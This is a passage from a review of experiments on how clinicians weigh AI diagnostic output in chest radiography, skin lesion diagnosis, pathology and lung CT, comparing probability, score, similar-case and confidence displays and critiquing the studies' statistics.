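In the model from the previous section, b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own log-odds. Those log-odds come from the radiologist's unaided reading of the case, and the final belief comes from the slider in a condition with AI for the same case. The evidence in the AI output has to be estimated.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the log likelihood ratio of the AI output using gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. They trained the trees to predict the panel's verdict from the AI output, then subtracted the log-odds of the base rate from the predicted log-odds. This gives the ratio for someone who has not seen the X-ray. Adding the radiologist's unaided probabilities as inputs to the trees gives the ratio for someone who has seen it.

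A radiologist's reading of the same X-ray varies from day to day, and this noise would distort the weights. To reduce the distortion, Agarwal and colleagues used other radiologists' readings of the same case to isolate the stable part of a reading. They then fitted three versions of the model and compared them using the J-statistic, which is lower for a better fit.

| What the radiologist is assumed to do | b | d | J-statistic |
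|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the overlap between the AI's reading and their own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allow for the overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allow for the overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version that ignores the overlap fits far better than the others. This implies that radiologists make both mistakes described in the previous section, automation neglect (b is well below d) and signal dependence neglect. The weights were similar when the analysis covered more of the findings that the AI predicts (b = 0.26, d = 1.07) and when it covered only the overall judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal (b = 0.24, d = 0.89).

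In the earlier example, with a base rate of 10%, a clinician at 20% and an AI output of 80%, applying the estimated weights to the AI's log likelihood ratio (3.58) and the clinician's log-odds (−1.39) gives

0.26 × 3.58 + 0.88 × (−1.39) = −0.29

which is a probability of about 43%, compared with a correct figure of 90% for independent readings or 80% for fully overlapping ones. Moving from 20% to 43% corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.38, almost exactly what Bailey and colleagues found for advisers of neutral quality. So a radiologist can treat the AI like an ordinary adviser and still fall far short of what its evidence justifies.

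The shortfall matters for the patient when it keeps the radiologist's estimate below the threshold for action. If that threshold is 33%, the radiologist at 43% would still order a follow-up. A radiologist who started at 10% would reach only 27% and would not order one, although independent evidence of this strength should have raised their estimate to 80%.

The model also predicts where AI output will help and where it will harm. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's reading as independent, then compared the observed change in error with the change that perfect updating would have produced.

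| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Observed change in error | Change with perfect updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Belief moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Belief moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Weighted by their shares, the observed changes add up to about +0.2 points, which is why the AI appeared to have no effect on average. Perfect updating would have reduced the error by almost 8 points. The changes go in the directions the theory predicts, but the fitted model is wrong about their sizes. It predicts a gain of only 1.8 points in the top row, where radiologists gained 9.5. These cases are also sorted partly by the unaided reading, so chance variation between readings may have exaggerated the contrast.

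### Distrust, confusion, incentives and liability

Few participants expressed distrust of the AI, which is the most obvious alternative explanation. In a survey at the end, 16% said the AI was inaccurate and 13% said it was unlikely to be helpful in practice. People may say in a survey that they trust software but ignore it at work, so the pattern of errors is better evidence. Distrust alone would produce automation neglect. With d close to 1, neglect would not make readings worse on average, but readings did get worse when the AI was uncertain.

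Participants are also unlikely to have simply misunderstood the task. Before starting, they studied 50 X-rays with their AI outputs and had to answer every quiz question correctly. Of the 104 who later commented on the tool, only two seemed confused, according to a language model that sorted the comments. However, the quiz didn't cover whether agreement between the AI and the radiologist counts as independent confirmation, so participants could pass it while wrongly believing that it does.

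Agarwal and colleagues tested whether weak incentives mattered by offering a randomly chosen group in the separate-cases and two-pass designs a chance of a $120 bonus for answers close to the panel's. When readers had only the X-ray and the AI output, those offered the bonus moved 5.4 points closer to the AI, compared with 3.3 points for the others, but they became no more accurate. A joint test of all the incentive effects on closeness to the AI was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The bonus may have made radiologists follow the AI more, but it did not help them recognize when to follow it. The test also left out the repeated-cases design, which supplied about 70% of the observations used to estimate the weights. Its participants worked for a Vietnamese hospital group and received no payment, although they performed about as well as the others.

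Fear of liability could make radiologists reluctant to rule out a disease that the AI has flagged. However, they lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so they were not always reporting the higher of their own probability and the AI's, although that rule could explain why uncertain outputs raised their estimates. It is harder to exclude the possibility that they revised downwards less readily than upwards. A more flexible model that allowed for curved responses gave nearly the same boundary between ordering and not ordering a follow-up, which suggests that any such asymmetry was small.

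### How well calibrated were the AI and the radiologists?

Agarwal and colleagues did not publish a calibration curve for the displayed percentages, but their appendix suggests the percentages were too high. The AI's average output in the separate-cases design was about 31%. The panel judged the two main findings to be present in 14.7% of cases and 19.4% of X-rays to be abnormal overall. It is unclear which findings the 31% average covers, but no group of findings in the appendix was nearly that common by the panel's standard.

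This changes how the radiologists' behaviour should be interpreted. It does not distort b directly, because the trees estimated what each output actually implied about the panel's verdict. Suppose a displayed 31% corresponded to a 15% chance of disease and the base rate was also 15%. The output would be uninformative, but anyone who took it literally would multiply their odds of disease by about 2.5. Participants had reason to take the outputs literally, since a quiz item described an output of 80% as a prediction that 80 out of 100 cases have the disease.

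Some of the harm from mid-range outputs may therefore come from inflated percentages, not from radiologists failing to notice that the AI had read the same image. None of the three fitted models includes a radiologist who takes the display at face value. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the errors reflect faulty updating or correct updating based on a mistaken view of the AI. The cause matters for display design, because recalibrating the percentages would help if they are inflated but not if radiologists overlook the shared image. Repeating the experiment with locally recalibrated percentages would help to separate the two explanations.

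The radiologists' own calibration affects b even more. In a robustness check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced each unaided probability with the observed frequency of disease for reports of that kind. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best, but its weights became 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's own. With these weights, a clinician in the example whose recalibrated estimate was 20% would reach 78% instead of 43%.

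These weights are so close that radiologists barely favour their own evidence over the AI's, and mainly pull both towards even odds. However, even the best of the three models in this version of the analysis fits poorly, with a J-statistic of 93, and recalibrating the unaided estimates but not the final ones may mix two different scales. The check still shows that the 0.26 figure depends on taking the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. The evidence that they ignored the overlap is more robust, because the model that assumes this fitted best in both analyses.

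### A panel standard, an older AI and an unplanned test

Whether the AI outperforms most radiologists also depends on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five-expert panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% of radiologists if those participants had seen the clinical history, and 48% if they had seen only the X-ray. This standard favours unaided radiologists because it scores them on how closely they agree with one another. But when the panel is the standard, a radiologist who follows the AI appears to have made a mistake if the AI is right and all five experts are wrong.

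The average effect of AI output also varies with the standard, from a 0.6-point reduction in error against the panel's unrounded average probability to a 1.9-point increase against the participants who had seen only the X-ray. AI assistance brought no large average gain under any of these standards. Confident and uncertain outputs still had opposite effects under the alternative standards.

CheXpert was seven years old when the 2026 version of the study came out, and it worked on images of only 320 by 320 pixels. A better model would probably give fewer mid-range outputs, which were the harmful ones, so showing its probabilities could help on average even if radiologists weighed them the same way. But underweighting a more accurate AI would also waste more information.

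Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment and its two main findings in advance, but not the procedure for estimating and comparing the models, so the model estimates are more exploratory than the treatment effects. The estimates assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything their reading of the X-ray shares with the AI's. If two radiologists both say 20% but have noticed different things, the same AI output may carry different evidence for each, and the estimate of what they should have believed will be wrong.

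### Which radiologists benefit

The average weights hide large differences between radiologists. On the two main findings, 48% of radiologists improved with AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for traits that predict who benefits. They analysed 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings, and measured error on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all findings, the effect of AI ranged from 1.3 points more error for one radiologist to 1.4 points less for another. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict the effect.

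Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they improved with it either. Yu and colleagues showed that using the same readings to measure both initial skill and improvement produced a strong but spurious correlation, because an unlucky first reading makes a radiologist look weak and then much improved. When they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

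The AI's own errors mattered more. When its output was within 20 points of the panel's average probability, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points, though only 371 assessments fell into this group. The direction of the AI's error also mattered, as outputs 20 to 40 points too high increased radiologists' error by 2.9 points, while outputs 20 to 40 points too low reduced it by 2.7 points. An AI probability that is too low can still help if the radiologist's own estimate is even lower. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from these comparisons, because the cases the AI gets wrong differ from the others in many ways.

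Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked again at all 227 radiologists and also measured the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, a gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with gaining about 0.5 percentage points more accuracy from AI (p = 0.026). Once Martin accounted for this gap, less accurate radiologists also gained more.

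The idea is plausible, since radiologists who know when their own judgement is unreliable can better judge when to defer, but the evidence is tentative. The confidence gap on its own predicted nothing. Its association with benefit was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error, and it narrowly missed significance when he weighted every radiologist equally (p = 0.054). He had not preregistered the analysis. The result also does not show that improving radiologists' calibration would make AI more useful to them.

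Radiologists also differ in how often they accept AI findings in practice, and this can change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Some radiologists still rejected half of the scans that the AI flagged as positive, while others accepted almost all of them. Overall, the rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. An experiment that lasts a few sessions can't capture this change. The fall doesn't by itself show better judgement, because radiologists who get used to the software may also accept its errors more readily.

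### Prostate, brain and colonoscopy studies

Under-reliance also appears with simpler displays. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans. They made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's yes or no with an outline of any suspicious area, and could revise. Biopsies or surgery had established the correct diagnosis, a firmer standard than a panel's opinion. Accuracy was 63.2% for the radiologists alone, 66.2% after they saw the AI's answer and 69.3% for the AI alone.

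When the AI disagreed with them, the radiologists changed their diagnosis only 20.4% of the time. When they kept their own answer despite the disagreement, they were right 44.4% of the time and the AI was right the other 55.6%. Switching in all of these cases would have gained each radiologist only about two correct diagnoses over the 75 scans. The AI's bare yes-or-no answers also gave them little help in telling when it was likely to be right.

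At least a month later, the same radiologists read 100 scans, half of them from the earlier set. Chen and colleagues told each radiologist the radiologist's own accuracy and the AI's, then showed the AI output from the start. Agreement with the AI rose slightly, from 75.5% to 78.4%. On the 50 repeated scans, accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% in the first round and 70.0% for the AI alone. Knowing that the AI was more accurate overall did not help radiologists use it better on individual patients. The study had only eight participants and made both changes together, so it can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of seeing the AI output first.

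*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports a wider gap. Eleven radiologists had a balanced accuracy of 0.698 alone and 0.743 with AI, while the AI alone reached 0.824. When the AI instead received support from the radiologists, it reached 0.841. The radiologists' assessments evidently added useful information, and the software combined them with its own predictions more accurately than the radiologists did.

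Results from colonoscopy are more encouraging. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors combined AI advice with their own opinion more nearly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Colonoscopy differs from chest radiography in both the task and the software, so we cannot tell what caused the difference. Still, the result is evidence against treating a weight of 0.26 as a fixed trait of clinicians that designers could correct by exaggerating every probability.

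## Format comparisons: probabilities, single scores and similar cases from one classifier

Agarwal and colleagues gave all their radiologists the same display, a list of percentages, so their experiment can't show whether another format would have led to better decisions. Tschandl and colleagues compared three formats. They trained one network to recognize seven kinds of pigmented skin lesion, showed clinicians its output in each format, and measured how much each one improved the clinicians' diagnoses.

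### Only full lists of probabilities improved accuracy

The 302 readers came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Each test contained 28 images, four of each diagnosis. Readers chose one of the seven diagnoses from the image alone, then saw one kind of support and chose again. The network's output appeared as multiclass probabilities, a malignancy score or similar cases. For comparison, some images came with crowd percentages, which showed how often people in an earlier study had chosen each diagnosis.

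| Support | Accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.6 seconds |
| Multiclass probabilities from the AI | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Multiclass probabilities from the crowd | Rose | 4.5 seconds |
| Malignancy score from the AI | Did not improve | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar cases from the AI | Did not improve | 16.5 seconds |

Readers took a second look at the image with every kind of support, so the second look can't explain why only some kinds helped. Differences in skill between readers can't explain it either, because nearly all of them used all four kinds.

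The gain with the AI's probabilities was large, but readers could have achieved it by copying the network's first choice. The network's accuracy averaged 77.7% over the seven diagnoses, and the tests contained equal numbers of each, so a reader who always copied it would have scored about 78%. When readers overruled the network, they lost about as much accuracy as they gained.

Tschandl and colleagues conclude that good AI support makes diagnosis more accurate than either people or AI alone. Their clearest evidence is a calculation that averaged the network's probabilities with the votes of three to five readers. This average was right for 81.0% of images, compared with 76.9% for the network and 73.7% for the votes. The readers' opinions therefore contained information that the network lacked. A small group has more of this information than one person, but individual readers who looked at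 the network's percentages seem to have added almost none.

The mix of cases also affects the size of the gain. The AI's probabilities helped most with pigmented actinic keratosis, a sun-related growth, where accuracy rose by 31.5 points. This diagnosis made up a seventh of each test and accounts for about a third of the overall gain. In the collection that supplied the images, it made up only 3% of cases, while moles made up 57%. The benefit in a clinic would depend much more on how much the probabilities help with moles.

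### When readers changed their diagnosis

When readers changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's probabilities, they nearly always switched to the one the network ranked first. They tended to keep a diagnosis that differed from the top-ranked one only if the network ranked theirs second or third. They also switched more often when the top-ranked diagnosis was far ahead of their own. Both habits make sense if the percentages are reliable, since the network is more likely to be right about melanoma when it gives melanoma 88% and a mole 4% than when it gives them 48% and 41%.

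Less experienced readers changed their diagnoses more often. Those with under a year of experience changed 26.0%, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years. Less experienced readers also gained more, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), and experience accounts for only about 3% of the variation in gain between readers.

The AI's influence also varied with readers' confidence, which Tschandl and colleagues inferred from speed. They counted an answer as confident if the reader gave it faster than their own average. When experts disagreed with the network's first choice, they switched 29.8% of the time if they had answered quickly and 53.9% if they had answered slowly. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the slow answers and fell by 0.7 points on the quick ones. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it.

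This advice goes somewhat beyond the data. Only 15 readers had more than ten years of experience, and the 95% confidence interval for their quick answers runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 5.4. Speed is also an imperfect sign of confidence, because everyone answers quickly when an image is easy. The result may partly mean that experts need no help with easy lesions, which is less useful to know than whether they should trust their own judgement on hard ones.

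### Falsified probabilities

A follow-up experiment with 155 readers tested whether they could tell when the list was wrong. Tschandl and colleagues mixed the network's real output with falsified output. To falsify it, they took images that the network had diagnosed correctly and rearranged the percentages so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis came first. The median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with the real output and fell by 6.3 points with the falsified output. The falsified output reduced accuracy in every experience group, including readers with more than ten years of practice.

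The loss shows that a full list of probabilities does not protect clinicians from wrong output, but a network's own mistakes could cause a larger or smaller loss. The loss might be smaller because a network that makes a real mistake may give the right diagnosis almost as high a probability, which can warn the clinician. Rearranging the percentages of a correct output can remove that warning by putting a high probability on a wrong diagnosis. But real mistakes may also be harder to spot, because they are more likely to involve lesions that look alike. A randomly chosen diagnosis is often implausible, and a dermatologist who sees "vascular lesion 85%" beside an obvious mole can reject it at once.

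*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron and colleagues, 2020) measured how often dermatologists adopted a neural network's mistakes. Twelve dermatologists each sorted 100 images into melanomas and moles, first alone and then with AI support. According to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), the dermatologists saw their earlier answer beside the AI output and knew how well the classifier performed. They caught 74.6% of melanomas with AI and 59.4% without it, and their accuracy on moles barely changed. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time.

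That rate is not directly comparable with the median loss of 6.3 points. The 39% covers only cases that the dermatologist had initially got right, about ten per person, and has a confidence interval from 23% to 56%. The 6.3 points are a net change over all the falsified images, including those that the reader had already got wrong. If readers were initially right about 64% of the time, as in the main experiment, they lost roughly a tenth of their correct answers. That share may have been so low because the errors were implausible, though choosing between seven diagnoses instead of two could also have contributed.

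### Would a malignancy score work better for biopsy decisions?

Tschandl and colleagues explain their main result by saying that the form of support should match the task. A malignancy score doesn't show which of three malignant diagnoses is right, so it helps little when the task is to choose one of seven diagnoses. They suggest it may be useful for a simple decision, such as whether to do a biopsy.

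Their measure of accuracy would have missed some of that usefulness. Suppose a reader calls a lesion a mole, sees a malignancy score of 84% and changes the answer to melanoma, but the lesion is a basal cell carcinoma. Both answers count as wrong, although the second would have led to a biopsy and the first might not have.

The readers' changes of diagnosis suggest that they used the score sensibly. When they switched between benign and malignant, they behaved on average as if the threshold for malignancy were below 25%, even though nobody had told them what threshold to use or how accurate the AI was. This threshold balanced catching cancers and clearing harmless lesions better than 50% would have, and it fits the principle that missing a cancer is worse than doing a needless biopsy.

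Tschandl and colleagues applied a 17% cut-off, taken from the readers' behaviour, to photographs that 93 high-risk patients had taken of their own skin. The cut-off also worked fairly well here, with the network flagging 95.2% of the patients who had skin cancer and clearing 59.2% of those who did not. No clinician used the score in this test, and the sample contained no melanomas, so the result shows only that the score contains useful information for a yes-or-no decision.

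Only one experiment in the paper measured decisions about surgery, and it used the full list of probabilities. Eleven doctors reconsidered lesions they had previously examined in person, without being told the patients had been theirs. With the AI's probabilities, they switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no corresponding increase in malignant lesions left in place. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. However, the study included only lesions surgeons had removed, so some decisions might have shifted towards monitoring on a second look even without AI.

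The full list therefore seems to help with biopsy decisions too, and it contains everything in the malignancy score. The score could still work better if it saved clinicians effort or kept them from focusing on the first-ranked diagnosis. For example, a list that puts a mole first at 40% may look reassuring even if the three malignant diagnoses add up to 45%. But a single score doesn't show which cancer is likely, and a possible melanoma is more urgent than a possible actinic keratosis.

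Settling the question would require randomizing clinicians to see either the score or the list and recording whether they choose a biopsy. Marchetti and colleagues recorded the right outcomes, asking dermatologists for a melanoma probability and a management choice before and after they saw the AI output, but did not compare displays. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026) reports that dermatologists with AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.7% in a 2023 study by Winkler. That study had only one assisted group, so it can show that AI support is useful for a two-way decision but not which display makes it most useful.

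### How similar-case retrieval works, and why it failed here

Similar-case retrieval treats the numbers a network computes internally for an image as coordinates in a space with many dimensions. The software then retrieves the images with known diagnoses that lie nearest to the patient's image.

The nearest images can also produce a diagnosis by majority vote. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features* (Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with softmax probabilities from the same networks. On three collections of skin images, the 16 nearest images identified malignant lesions with AUCs of 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852, compared with 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847 for softmax. Retrieval did clearly better when networks trained on only three diagnoses were tested on images of eight. It scored about 0.37 and 0.40 on a 0-to-1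 measure of how well each method ranked the diagnoses, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for softmax. The softmax layer could not name any diagnosis beyond its three, but retrieval could take others from the labels of the retrieved images.

Similar cases can therefore carry as much diagnostic information as a list of probabilities, but the display in the 2020 comparison removed much of it. Readers always saw four images of each diagnosis, so they couldn't count the images to see which diagnosis was most common among the nearest matches. Even if 14 of the 16 nearest images were melanomas, the screen showed four melanomas and 24 images of other lesions. Readers had to find the best match by eye, a task similar to the one they had already found difficult. They enlarged few of the images and looked at fewer as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that another form of retrieval might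 still help.

A skin study with a different layout found a large gain in accuracy. Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, showed readers the six nearest images whatever their diagnoses, each with a coloured border indicating its label. One experienced dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 images, then did so again a day later with the retrieved images. Their average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. False diagnoses of melanoma fell from 171 to 81, and missed melanomas fell from 21 to 14 out of 64.

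With this layout, readers could count the labels. Five moles and one melanoma, for example, gave them a top diagnosis and a rough probability. A majority vote among the six images was correct 89.2% of the time. The contrast with the earlier experiment suggests that similar cases help mainly when they show the network's top diagnosis, but the studies also differed in their networks, readers and mix of cases. Gassner and colleagues had no group that diagnosed the images twice without support, and readers may have remembered the images after only one day, even though the images were rotated by 180 degrees.

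### Letting clinicians refine the search

Software and clinicians may also disagree about what counts as similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, a study of chest CT scans, one radiologist gave high similarity ratings to 76.4% of the retrieved scans and another to 53.2%. A network may match two images by a feature unrelated to the diagnosis, such as the stain on a tissue sample.

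Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built SMILY, a system that searches for tissue images resembling a new sample and lets pathologists refine the results. Pathologists could crop the sample to the part that mattered, pick good results and search for more like them, or move a slider to ask for more or less of a medical feature, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. To build a slider, Cai and colleagues had pathologists mark which images contained the feature, then found the direction in the system's coordinate space that best separated these images from others. Moving the slider shifts the search point along that direction. About 20 marked images were enough to find a direction close to the one from the full set.

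Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with a plain grid of similar images. On seven-point scales, they rated the images found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and SMILY itself as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). All twelve preferred SMILY. Their accuracy did not differ detectably between the two systems, but with 72 readings of deliberately contentious images, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

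Pathologists trusted the software more without a measurable gain in accuracy, but some also became more critical of it, using the tools to test it and to work out whether a mistake was theirs or the software's. This could help them rely on it appropriately, although the experiment did not measure whether they became better at rejecting misleading results. Refinement also takes time. Each round of picking example images took a median of 86 seconds, and each round with the sliders took 15, while Tschandl and colleagues' readers had already begun to neglect a display that took 16.5 seconds in total.

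### Similar cases without a prediction

Some designers withhold the AI's answer so that clinicians have to think for themselves. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures on 18 X-rays. After each doctor's first answer, the software showed the two most similar past cases with that diagnosis and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. It gave no label or probability for the new X-ray.

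Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, not a statistically significant change (p = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 of 288 answers, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. Cabitza and colleagues used a test that does not account for the same doctors answering twice. A paired test on the 16 changes gives a p-value of about 0.21, which is still not significant. They estimate that confirming an effect this small would take about 6,000 decisions.

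| | Six nearest skin images | Two cases for the doctor's answer, one against |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 224 of 340 (66%) | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Right answers lost | 20 of 560 (4%) | 5 of 227 (2%) |

Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer with either display, but for different reasons. The skin images usually pointed to the right diagnosis, so readers seldom saw a misleading set. Of the 20 correct answers they abandoned, 12 were changed to match a wrong majority vote among the images. The spine display seldom changed anyone's mind, which is unsurprising because two of its three cases always support the doctor's first answer. It limits over-reliance but leaves most mistakes uncorrected. It can also mislead clinicians when a fracture is hard to see on an X-ray, as in one example where the most similar past cases had no fracture.

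The doctors' opinions of the spine display were a poor guide to whether it made them more accurate. Residents found it more useful than specialists did, but six of the ten specialists became more accurate and none of the six residents did.

Ud Din and colleagues describe the rise from 78.8% to 80.9% as significant and count it among the evidence that example-based displays have the most consistently positive results. The p-value does not support this reading. The strongest study supporting their conclusion had 118 non-expert participants and tested computer-generated images altered to change the AI's prediction, not past cases. Similar cases could plausibly improve decisions without encouraging over-reliance, but this is still largely untested in clinicians.

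### Similar cases for lung disease

Retrieval may be more useful when clinicians have to consider diseases they rarely see. Interstitial lung diseases, a large group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, are a good example because many look alike on CT scans and radiologists often consult reference works. The largest gains come from *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021), in which three novices were right in 18%, 28% and 44% of cases alone and in 84%, 82% and 90% with retrieval. The system also included a textbook and let them narrow the results by clinical information such as smoking, so the similar images may account for only part of the improvement.

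Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022) found that retrieving similar cases made readers of differing experience more accurate and more consistent with one another. Agreement between them rose from 0.32 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Coreline Soft, which makes the software, reports in *Deep learning based ILD diagnosis by chest CT* that accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9% for eight readers.

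A more realistic experiment found a smaller effect. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), eight radiologists could use any reference source they liked, and in the second phase they could also use the retrieval system. The paper reports a trend towards higher accuracy, from 34.7% to 42.2%, but these figures cover only cases in which the radiologist looked something up.

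| | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist looked something up | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 |
| Radiologist looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

Over all readings, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points. Radiologists looked things up more often when retrieval was available, presumably including for moderately difficult cases they would otherwise have diagnosed unaided. Moving such cases into the top row can raise the percentages in both rows even if no diagnosis changes. The time savings were clearer, at 31.3% after statistical adjustment. But the second phase took place about a year after the first. The radiologists had reported a few hundred more chest scans by then, so some of the extra speed may come from practice.

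*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise in correct answers from 35.7% to 53.6%, but this compares different sets of patients. When the two residents read the same 14 scans first without retrieval and then with it, their combined correct answers rose from 10 to 13 out of 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When retrieval was optional, one resident's use fell from 12 of 14 scans to 8 in a later session, while the other's rose from 6 to 7.

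### A bare label or the full list?

Multiclass probabilities had an advantage over a malignancy score, but Tschandl and colleagues had no group that saw only the name of the top-ranked diagnosis, so the result does not show that clinicians need the probabilities. The name alone would also have answered the question readers faced, and always following it would have matched their accuracy with the full list. In Chen and colleagues' study, prostate radiologists saw a yes or no but never the probabilities behind it.

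Two invented lesions show what a list could add for a reader whose first answer was "mole".

| | First lesion | Second lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Top-one label | Melanoma | Melanoma |
| Malignancy score | 93% | 52% |
| Probability of melanoma | 88% | 48% |
| Probability of a mole | 4% | 41% |

The label gives the reader equal reason to switch in both cases. The list favours melanoma over a mole by 22 to 1 for the first lesion but by less than 1.2 to 1 for the second, where a reader with a good reason to suspect a mole should probably keep that answer. Tschandl and colleagues' readers seem to have noticed such differences, because their switching depended on both the size of the gap and the rank of their own diagnosis, neither of which a label alone shows.

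Noticing a gap helps only if large gaps go with correct predictions, and the falsified lists show what can happen when they don't. A list might also lead a reader to keep a wrong diagnosis because it ranks second, which a plain label would not encourage. A fair comparison would show clinicians either the label or the list from the same network, including its real mistakes, and count separately how often each display led them to correct their errors and how often it led them to abandon correct answers.

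## Experiments on displayed confidence and uncertainty

A full list of probabilities shows how sure the AI is only indirectly, through the gap between the top two. A confidence display shows this directly, so clinicians can follow confident output and question uncertain output. Few experiments have tested whether clinicians do this, and most of those measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI, not whether the AI was right when they agreed.

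### When a confidence figure helps

A confidence figure can help clinicians tell good advice from bad only if the AI makes most of its mistakes at low confidence, and even then patients may not benefit. Suppose an AI labels 100 scans as diseased or healthy and gets 80 right. It marks 60 outputs as confident, of which 55 are right, and 40 as uncertain, of which 25 are right. Clinicians who don't see the marks follow 80% of both kinds. Seeing the marks doesn't change that rate for confident outputs but lowers it to 40% for uncertain ones.

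| | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without marks | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
| With marks | 54 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 64 |

Marking the AI's uncertain outputs reduces clinicians' agreement with wrong outputs by 30 percentage points and with correct outputs by only 12.5. But four fewer patients get a correct diagnosis, because most of the uncertain outputs are correct and the clinicians cannot tell which are wrong. The marks would help only clinicians who read the uncertain scans more accurately than the AI.

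Clinicians also need to know what the figure means. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed high-school students knee X-rays with a confidence figure that measured how far the AI's probability was from an even split. A probability of 75% appeared as 50% confidence, which a reader could easily mistake for a coin toss. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* points out that a single figure can also mix two kinds of uncertainty. The disease may look ambiguous to anyone, or the AI may have seen too few similar cases in training. An expert is more likely to know better than the AI in the second situation.

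### Do clinicians agree less with uncertain output?

The most detailed results come from Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Their 28 participants, mostly radiologists and oncologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. Each participant saw four AI displays in a fixed order, with ten images per display. The first display gave only the diagnosis, the second added probabilities, and the last two also marked the tumour's location. The researchers counted a prediction as high-confidence if its top probability was at least 90%, and compared answers with those given under the first display.

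| Change from label only | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (five-point scale) | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.12) |
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.16 (p = 0.02) | +0.10 (p = 0.17) |
| Accuracy | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |

Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. However, the increase in trust was not statistically significant, and the evidence for over-reliance is a 1.5-point fall in accuracy whose p-value (0.020) looks wrong. It implies a standard error of about 0.6 points, while the 8.7-point fall on low-confidence images (p = 0.675) implies one of about 21 points. Two estimates from the same model and data should not differ so much in precision. If the two p-values were swapped by mistake, the standard errors become 3.6 and 3.7 points. Accuracy therefore probably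 fell on the low-confidence images rather than the high-confidence ones.

The display may not have caused that fall either. An AI tends to be unsure about difficult images and to get more of them wrong, whereas the label-only stage mixed easy and difficult images. Clinicians might have agreed less with the AI on the difficult images, and made more mistakes on them, even without seeing any percentages. A fair test would show the same images with and without the percentage. Rezaeian and colleagues also did not report results separately for right and wrong advice.

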